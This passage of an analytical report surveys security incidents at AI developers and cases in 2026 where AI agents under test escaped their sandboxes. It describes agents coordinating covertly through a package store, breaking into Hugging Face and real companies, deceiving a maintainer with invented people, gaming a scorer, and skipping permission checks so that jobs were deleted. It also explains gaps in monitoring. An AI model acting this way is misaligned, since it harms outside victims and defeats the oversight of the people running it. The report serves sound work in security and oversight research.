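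### A hacker in the staff forum, and an engineer at Google

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology, and stole details of its design. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*, says that training data, algorithms and customer data apparently stayed safe. OpenAI told its staff and board that April. According to Digital Trends (2024), it did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out about 15 months later, when the *Times* and Fortune (2024) reported the breach in the same week. OpenAI has not explained how the hacker got in, how long the intrusion lasted or who noticed it.

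OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing the breach mainly concerned other people's data, but the hacker had taken the company's own secrets. Participants in RAND's workshop on research secrets worried about this kind of leak.

The theft at Google lasted much longer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, worked on the systems that let Google's chips train very large models. According to the US Justice Department, he began copying confidential documents in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He pasted text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him evade the software that monitored files leaving the company. Meanwhile he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Google discovered the uploads at the end of 2023, after learning that he had presented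 himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his start-up. Prosecutors announced his arrest in March 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

Google had already paid for monitoring, and Ding got around it with a notes program. Better software might have caught him, so more spending would more plausibly have helped here than in the other cases. But he needed some of these documents for his job, and software can't easily distinguish an engineer reading a design to use it from one reading it to steal it. Google could have limited the damage by giving him access to fewer documents.

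### Files left in the open

In January 2025, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek was becoming famous worldwide, the security company Wiz examined its public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could read and alter without a password. The database contained more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys for DeepSeek's own software. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it, and Wiz disclosed the exposure on 29 January. It is unclear how long the database had been open or whether anyone else had found it before Wiz.

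On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that included a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the program's source code, about half a million lines. An outside developer noticed and posted the discovery the same day, and other people had made copies by the time Anthropic withdrew the file. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. The leak exposed the harness around the model, but not the model weights. The harness code is useful to competitors and to anyone looking for flaws in it.

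Setting a password is free, and an engineer could write an automatic check for stray files in a release in about a day. DeepSeek had become famous faster than it could have checked its systems, but Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue and years of experience publishing software.

### Claude Mythos Preview

A week after the Claude Code mistake, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic offered it to Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other large companies, and to about 40 other organisations, to help them secure their own systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced.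 (VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) gives the date.) Bloomberg's source supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used this person's login, and used details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, to work out where to find Mythos. These details included the naming formats Anthropic had used for previous models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks and gave the model simple ones, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. The head of a cybersecurity company told SiliconANGLE that the break-in had needed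 only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". He sells a competing approach to security, but the published details support his account.

Mercor had lost about four terabytes of data because hackers had tampered with LiteLLM, an open-source tool it used. Anthropic could in principle inspect Mercor, but it would have had to inspect Mercor's suppliers too to find this weakness. As in Varian's weakest-link model, Anthropic's own effort made little difference once a contractor's login and another company's leaked files were enough to find the AI model.

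Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes what looks like the same incident, though public accounts of it do not link it to the Bloomberg story. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a handful of workers at data-labeling vendors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send questions to a model. They had used the key on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview.

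The two accounts very probably describe one event, because it would be a strange coincidence if two separate groups had reached the same restricted model through vendors in the same two weeks. The accounts agree on the month, the model and the involvement of a vendor. The timing also matches, since the contractors could reach Mythos for roughly two weeks and Bloomberg published its story exactly two weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could use other unreleased models too, which is consistent with a key that gave access to several models. The accounts differ mainly on the route. The press describes one contractor's login and a guess at the model's location, while Anthropic describes a flaw in a data-collection platform and more than one contractor. These could be parts of the same break-in, in which the group used the login to get onto the platform, obtained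 the key through the flaw, and guessed which model to request.

If so, the risk report adds some details missing from the press coverage. Nobody took the weights or reached customer data. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The route had been open for several weeks, but Mythos was reachable through it for only about two of them. Together with the press account of access on the first day, this suggests that the route was open before Mythos could be reached through it, and that Anthropic made its most restricted model accessible from a system it had not checked well enough.

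On the same vendor platforms, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and Anthropic relied on its vendors to vet them. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught, so the fault did not show up in those records. Anthropic later had another model search the 133 million exchanges from this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from contractors whose job was to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The fault shows how little attention Anthropic had paid to these platforms, though it was neither an intrusion nor a leak. Anthropic had not considered them as a source of risk in its previous risk report,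 in February.

### Malicious code on two OpenAI devices

In May 2026 an attacker took over the release process of TanStack, a popular collection of open-source software for building websites. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, according to Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. Two OpenAI employees' devices downloaded the malicious code, which then searched for passwords and keys in the source code the employees could read.

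OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) reports that the attacker took "only limited credential material" and that the company found no sign of further intrusion. The same code repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, which a thief could use to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI had seen no fake apps, but it replaced the certificates, so Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

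In April, OpenAI had already replaced its Mac certificates after downloading a corrupted version of Axios, another open-source package, Hackread reported. It then began installing new protections on employees' devices. One sets a minimum age for outside packages, so that a device refuses any version too new for other people to have spotted a problem with it. The two devices did not yet have these settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

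This kind of setting takes almost no effort to apply on one device, but a company with thousands of devices has to test it and check that it does not stop people from working. OpenAI was making the right changes but had not finished when the second attack came. Still, attackers had been corrupting open-source packages for years, and OpenAI sped up its work on the problem only after an incident of its own.

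### From a help forum to OpenAI's source code

Two months later, Hacktron security researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini started from OpenAI's public help forum and gained access to its internal source code in less than 72 hours. The three, who work at the security start-up, had been looking for flaws at AI companies for some months, and they published their account that September as *Hacking OpenAI* (2026).

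The forum runs on Discourse, software made and hosted by another company. When someone uploads an image in the format iPhones use, Discourse passes it to an open-source component called libheif. Libheif's maintainers had changed the faulty code about a year earlier but had not labelled the change as a security fix, so the forum was still running the old version. On 25 July 2026, the researchers used a specially made image to take control of the forum. Anthropic's Claude models helped them write the attack. One model had struggled with it over several sessions, and a newer one, released the evening before, produced a working version in about three hours.

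The researchers had control of a help forum that people could log in to with their OpenAI accounts. A mistake in OpenAI's login system let them take over the ChatGPT account of anyone who had logged in this way, including OpenAI employees. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to the company's code. The researchers had Codex propose one harmless change to the code to prove that they could, then stopped without reading the code.

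Something similar happened at Microsoft, where attackers used a key from a consumer system to open government mailboxes. Each company had connected a lightly guarded login system to a far more important one. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, argues that the main lesson is to keep the two separate, since a break-in at any other website using the same login would have had the same effect. He also blames the missing update and the lack of any alarm. Hacktron tried related attacks on other well-known companies, sending thousands of malformed images that crashed some of their systems, and says that only Shopify noticed.

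It is unclear how much the employee's account could have revealed. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the code store contains OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", according to *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026). (That article dates the break-in to June, but the researchers' own detailed timeline puts it in July.) OpenAI keeps much of its code in a single shared store, or monorepo. This lets engineers and their AI agents work across the whole codebase, but *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) points out that a monorepo does not separate projects the way individual stores do. Each agent connected to it also has standing access on behalf of its user. The researchers' proposed change was number 1,186,742, which gives some idea of how much work goes through the store.

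Trent puts the cost of the AI models for Hacktron's whole campaign, which covered many companies besides OpenAI, at under $3,000. That is within the budget RAND gives for a professional opportunist, the kind of attacker SL2 should stop. However, the three researchers were more skilled than most, and RAND's levels apply to model weights, not source code.

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the researchers' first report and later paid them $6,500 through its bug bounty programme. OpenAI stressed that the programme excludes the forum and that the payment was only for discovering the flaw in its own login system. Trent thinks $6,500 is tiny compared with what a hostile buyer would have offered. Raising rewards is one of the simpler ways to spend money on security, since it would give more skilled people a reason to look for flaws. Excluding the forum discouraged honest researchers from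 testing the place where this attack began.

### An agent that nobody was monitoring

Anthropic's August risk report also describes an incident that involved no intruder. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), old instructions caused the agent to start several others with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic neither recorded nor automatically monitored this employee's use of AI, so it found out only because the jobs were gone.

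Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still does not cover every employee and every use of sensitive clusters.

Much of the existing monitoring works by sampling. Other Claude models read a quarter of the important actions that agents take through common programming tools, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. If the sampling is random, an agent that makes 100 requests of the latter kind has an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.998^100) that a monitor reads at least one of them. Reading everything would require more computing power, so a bigger budget would help directly. But the agent in this incident was outside the monitoring, so no sampling rate would have caught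 it. An outside attacker who gained access to the same employee's account might also have gone unnoticed.

### What was missing

The table leaves out flaws that affect only a developer's customers and incidents in which models got into outside systems during tests, such as those described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). "Main cause" is a judgement, because most of the cases had more than one cause.

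| Case | Missing control | Who found it | How long it lasted | How the public learned | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum | Not published | Not published | Not published | Press, July 2024 | Unknown |
| Google trade secrets | Tighter limits on what an engineer could read and copy | Google | About 19 months from first upload to discovery | Prosecutors, March 2024 | Access |
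| DeepSeek database | A password | Wiz | Unknown | Wiz, January 2025 | Configuration |
| Claude Code source | A check of the files before release | Outside developer | Hours, though copies remain | Outside developer, March 2026 | Configuration |
| Mythos Preview | Limits on which models a vendor's key could reach | Outside tip | About two weeks | Press, April 2026 | Vendor |
| TanStack attack | A minimum age for outside packages | OpenAI | Not published | OpenAI, May 2026 | Vendor |
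| Help forum to source code | A barrier between forum logins and staff accounts | Hacktron | About ten hours, but the flaw was older | Hacktron, September 2026 | Configuration |
| Agent on Anthropic's cluster | Logging, and permission checks that an agent cannot skip | Anthropic, from the missing jobs | Not published | Anthropic, August 2026 | Monitoring |

No expensive defence was the main thing needed to prevent any of the seven cases with a known cause. Three were configuration errors, two came through outside suppliers (counting TanStack's volunteers as a supplier), one involved access and one involved monitoring. The theft at Google comes closest to an exception, because more expensive monitoring might have worked. None of the companies needed special processors, a network cut off from the internet or the other equipment that makes RAND's upper security levels so expensive.

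This fits the organisational view, which predicts that companies with billions to spend will still have vendors with weak security and forgotten settings. Three of the cases also happened around a launch or a burst of growth, as that view predicts, but AI developers release something so often that almost any date falls near a launch. Other parts of the view remain untested because the published accounts do not cover whether anyone had warned about these weaknesses beforehand, or whether a security team had asked for a delay and been overruled.

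Seven cases are also too few to rule out that a substantial share of security failures at AI developers are due to the lack of an expensive defence. Even if the true share were 35 per cent, a random sample of seven would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.65^7) of including none.

It seems more likely that nobody at OpenAI had the job of treating the help forum as a way into its source code than that the company lacked the budget to secure it. People who favour the budget view are right that each missing control looks cheap now because everyone knows where it was needed, and that OpenAI would have needed a large staff to check every website that accepts its logins, every component of each one and every setting on thousands of devices. But OpenAI could afford that staff, and three outsiders found the path in days with a few thousand dollars' worth of AI help.

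No one took the weights of a frontier model in any of these cases. Developers guard weights more heavily than anything else. Anthropic's risk report lists ten protections for them, including limits on how fast data can leave and a rule that two people must approve access. Some of these protections are expensive, and they may be working, but someone may also have copied weights without the developer noticing.

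### Who tells the public

In six of the eight cases, the public first heard about the problem from journalists, prosecutors or the people who had found it, rather than from the developer. OpenAI was the first to disclose the TanStack incident, and Anthropic was the first to disclose its runaway agent. OpenAI could hardly have kept the TanStack incident secret, since it had to ask all its Mac users to update their apps. The runaway agent is the only case that the developer could probably have kept secret.

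OpenAI has become more open about security failures since 2023. It disclosed the TanStack attack in less than two weeks and admitted that the two devices lacked a protection it had already decided to use. But it left the researchers to disclose the help forum incident, which they did seven weeks after it happened.

Anthropic has disclosed the most. Its risk report runs to 186 pages and corrects the company's earlier assessment of its own safety. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), noted that much of this disclosure was voluntary and said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. In August The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic still withholds a good deal. It redacted its caveats on six of the ten protections for model weights and withheld one incident entirely, although a Claude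 model it had asked to review the report argued that a version of the incident could have been published. The trust that can order an outside review of the report has not done so.

Three of the eight cases are Anthropic's, and one of them is in the table only because Anthropic chose to describe it. Google appears once, and Meta and xAI do not appear at all. Because the counts depend partly on what companies disclose, they are a poor measure of which company is more secure. Disclosure can also bring bad publicity, as The Next Web's headline about bioweapon filters shows, and rivals have probably noticed. When Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had broken into three outside systems during a test, Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety organisation, said it should have disclosed this sooner. "We cannot expect companies to voluntarily come forward", she said, according to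 an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026).

Thefts by states are probably the largest gap in the table, because few state attacks become public, according to RAND's experts. Ding's conviction for economic espionage is the only case in the table in which a court found intent to benefit a foreign government, and he was an employee who left a trail in his employer's systems. An intelligence service that used an unknown software flaw and erased its tracks would leave much less evidence.

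An invented example shows how much this could distort the count. Suppose that AI developers suffered ten serious break-ins, five through simple mistakes and five by states that only a very expensive defence could have stopped. If four-fifths of the break-ins through simple mistakes became public but only one in twenty of those by states, the public would know of about four of the first kind and usually none of the second. Simple mistakes would account for 94 per cent of the expected public cases, although they caused only half of the break-ins.

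## How AI models got out of their test environments in 2026

The agent that deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster damaged only Anthropic's own work. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models under test had targeted computers or people outside the test. OpenAI's is the most useful case for checking the organisational view, because the company published a dated record of what its staff saw and decided.

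OpenAI described these events in a technical report published on 26 August. The security company CrowdStrike checked the report's main findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. OpenAI also gave access to independent researchers, who studied how the models behaved, not how the company responded. Most of what follows about the staff's decisions is therefore OpenAI's own account.

### Three chances to stop

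OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the safeguards included in the versions its customers use. The models worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could install tools from Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Many sandboxes shared one Artifactory password.

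The problem began in training, before these tests. In May, agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May, some had used Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using it as a message board and also saw cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has not said whom the team told or whether anyone proposed stopping the training run. Stopping it would have been a real sacrifice, but a smaller remedy was available. In July, OpenAI removed the shared password from new work, which took two days together with related fixes.

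On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, though it is unclear whether the responders noticed. A pause would have lost some computing time and delayed a measurement. One of the models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pause would not have delayed a launch of that model.

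The agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised and took the system offline. They rebuilt it, removed the shared password, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July.

This was the easiest time to stop, because the tests had already stopped and OpenAI only had to delay restarting them. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident were unaware of the message board or of how much it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had seen it again on 27 June. At Equifax, too, a warning had failed to reach the right people. OpenAI's leaders repaired what looked like a software fault. If they had known how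 long the agents had been working together to get around restrictions, they would have had more reason to expect the agents to look for another fault.

### The intrusion, and who noticed

The agents were back on the internet in the first minutes of 8 July (UTC). They got out through the package store, using flaws its maker did not know about, then went further with passwords and keys that other people had left exposed online. They also set up a new message board.

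Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, read some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single server process to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Along the way, they broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base.

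Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its AI tools picked the intrusion out of routine security alerts and then helped staff reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The company announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but it could not identify the model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

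OpenAI's next useful alert concerned its own network. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's internal stores, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

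A bigger budget could plausibly have helped here by putting more people on weekend monitoring. The alert of 27 June and the crash of 4 July both fell on Saturdays. OpenAI has not said how many people were on duty, but it could certainly have paid for more.

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those passwords and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day. OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of the intrusion to connect it with its own models.

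### Hindsight or negligence

OpenAI says that the agents used unknown flaws and that the early signals are clearer in hindsight. Both points are partly right. No software update existed for the flaws that let the agents out, so patching would not have stopped them. But the message board in May required only the shared password, not a flaw. And Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the agents got deeper into OpenAI's own network on 19 July through a Linux flaw that was already public.

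OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post published the same day, it said they "should have".

Some outside experts judge OpenAI much more harshly. Jake Williams, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls the company's conduct "nothing short of negligence". He argues that the security team knew agents were exploiting Artifactory but did not add the monitoring needed to catch another attempt. His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit thinks the technical report makes OpenAI look worse because it reveals how many controls were missing.

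The charge fits the restart on 7 July better than the earlier decisions. In late May, a strange note in a package store was one oddity among a vast number of training runs, and OpenAI has not published how many other oddities turned out to be harmless. By 5 July it had found an administrator-level takeover of a system its agents used. Fixing the known flaw was sensible, but restarting without closer monitoring assumed that there were no others. (Williams was giving a professional opinion, not a legal one. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation.)

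OpenAI may also have received more general warnings. According to OODA Loop's summary of a *Financial Times* report, people with knowledge of the matter said someone had warned the company, after models escaped from earlier tests, that its training methods could lead to a hacking incident of this kind. The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear who received the warning. If they are right, this is the kind of unheeded warning that the organisational view predicts.

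Jason Keirstead, a technology executive quoted by The Stack, questioned why the sandboxes needed a connection to a system that fetched material from outside. OpenAI had connected them because models needed to install software. After the incident, it removed that system, Artifactory, from the sandboxes, which is the kind of fix Leveson and colleagues recommend.

Monitoring these tests would have cost more, but not much by OpenAI's standards. The company already used other models to read the written reasoning of its internal coding agents and of many models in training, but not of the models in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

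The independent review used about $400,000 of computing credits to study some 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. At that rate, a rough estimate for monitoring 30,000 agents is $9 million. The true cost should be lower, because the researchers also ran experiments and a monitor may only need to read each transcript once. Even $9 million is under 0.03 per cent of the $34 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent in 2025.

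OpenAI has since allowed on-call staff to end an experiment after the most severe alerts. They are expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Pausing by default has little downside beyond the time lost to false alarms. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who may approve a restart, which was the most important decision in July.

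### An open connection at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own tests on 23 July, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three had happened in tests built by an outside evaluator, Irregular. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open.

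The models were supposed to break into fictional companies. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It then used stolen passwords to get into a security company's database. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time it published its report, and neither had noticed the attack.

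In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no other case as serious. Few organisations could afford such a search, so money clearly helped Anthropic find out what had gone wrong. But an engineer can check in under a minute whether a machine has internet access, and neither company had done so carefully enough before the tests.

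The same evaluator, Irregular, was involved at Meta. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed an incident and said the model had internet access because of a mistake by Irregular. Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star. Two of the world's richest AI developers had thus relied on one vendor's set-up, and the same kind of error exposed both, as Varian's weakest-link model would predict.

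### Internet access by choice at AISI

AISI, a British government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given its models internet access so they could download tools, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended all the test runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, beginning on 25 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human maintainer refused the code.

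| Organisation | How the models reached the internet | Longest known delay before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a shared package store | Nine days for the Hugging Face intrusion | Victim's disclosure and an internal alert |
| Anthropic | Connection left open at Irregular | About seven months | Search of old transcripts |
| Meta | Connection left open at Irregular | Not published | Press report, then confirmation by Meta |
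| AISI | Permission from AISI | Three days | Internal alert |

After its alert, AISI reacted faster than OpenAI did, with far less money. But the alert came on a weekday morning, and AISI had 122 runs to deal with, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The comparison suggests that a small organisation can respond well, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have done everything within an hour.

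AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider this quickly enough as the models improved. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI. He thinks OpenAI judged the risk only once, at the start, and should have reassessed it each time the agents gained a new ability. This is what the seventh organisational factor, pace of change, would look like in a test laboratory, with the rules staying the same while the models they are supposed to contain become more capable every few months.

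### What the models' behaviour explains

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argues that OpenAI's model did not go rogue, since ExploitGym requires systems to hack. He blames the company's sloppiness instead. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

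Newport's account leaves out how much models differed under the same conditions. The best comparison comes from AISI, which tested seven models in one research environment. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. Since they shared that environment, AISI's organisation cannot explain the gap. But the numbers are small, and the runs were not fully independent, because some agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The models that never overstepped may also have been less able to do so.

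At OpenAI, the research prototype caused most of the damage, although Sol took part. For the testing organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the test's answers, but they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

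Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. One explained that the task was impossible and that its peers were already attacking, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Some refused to take part, but none alerted OpenAI. A company therefore can't count on agents to report each other, even when some object.

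Unsolvable tasks seem to have been an important trigger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Two of Anthropic's models also went looking on the internet after failing to reach their fictional targets, and faulty instructions at AISI sometimes made the intended solution appear not to exist. But some of AISI's agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

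The people who write the tests are responsible for this trigger. OpenAI could not delete every unsolved task, because a better model might solve some of them. But it could have let agents report a task as broken without being penalized, and it is now training models to report broken tasks. The instructions could also have been clearer. Anthropic's did not specify which systems were off limits, and AISI's did not forbid deceiving real people.

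Anthropic at first blamed its incidents mostly on the faulty set-up. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that they believed it. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in a later assessment. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had originally stopped by itself kept attacking in most of its reruns. Anthropic now thinks that its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

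These conclusions are compatible, because an attack needs both a way out and a model that will take it. Better-behaved models reduce the risk, but so far not by enough to make isolation unnecessary. In a test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer Claude models. At a rate of 30 per cent, the chance of at least one severely harmful run in ten is 97 per cent (1 − 0.7^10). The test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the risk in an ordinary run is much lower. But developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a small risk per run could lead to some harmful ones.

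Isolation can fail too, as OpenAI found, and so can monitoring. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. In Anthropic's tests, a second monitor, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

A developer's decisions also affect how likely its models are to try to break out. Anthropic looked for a cause in its training and did not find a definite one. OpenAI found that during one training run behind the prototype, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent broke into a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and got full credit. The prototype was also in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. If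 OpenAI had acted on what its team saw in late May, it might have had a less dangerous model to contain in July.

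## What developers give up in speed to gain security

If OpenAI had stopped its training run in late May 2026, when one of its teams saw agents using the package store as a message board, it would have lost some days of research and, by its standards, very little money. Many security measures delay researchers in this way, and a company racing its competitors may care more about the delay than the expense.

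In June 2024, OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* described the conflict between speed and security. It explained how the company protected its research computers and noted that researchers needed enough access to them to be productive.

### How security measures slow research

A researcher on an isolated network can't download new software from the internet, so someone else has to check it and bring it in. The systems that record results, keep logs and check logins often run outside the network, so the company has to build copies of them inside it. A model learning to search the web needs a stored copy of the web to practise on.

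Blocking outbound traffic by default is a milder measure that lets computers contact only the addresses on an approved list. A new tool fails until somebody adds the address it needs, and a researcher can lose an afternoon finding out why. If only a few people have access to the weights, a run that breaks at night may have to wait until one of them wakes up.

Two-person approval causes short delays that add up. Suppose a researcher needs to use protected weights four times a day, and the second person takes 15 minutes to respond each time. The researcher waits one hour in an eight-hour day. If researchers can do nothing else useful while they wait, a staff of 1,000 such researchers loses the work of 125 people.

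A rich company could hire about 143 more researchers to make up for this, but hiring cannot speed up a series of experiments in which each one depends on the result of the last. If a project needs 100 such experiments and security adds three hours to each 24-hour experiment, the project takes 112.5 days instead of 100, however many people the company employs. (All these numbers are invented.)

Monitoring uses computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that work took up a tenth of a developer's chips, monitoring it would need another 2 per cent. A developer can buy more chips, but not immediately. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan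 because it was short of computing power. During such a shortage, monitoring takes up chips that customers or researchers would otherwise use.

### Anthropic's effort from April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic said in August that its exposure had been growing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that its usual access controls and monitoring were not built for. Anthropic was also adding infrastructure too fast for a security team of fixed capacity to keep up.

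Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria make it harder for a manager to call people back when a product deadline approaches. However, Anthropic did not publish them, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they were.

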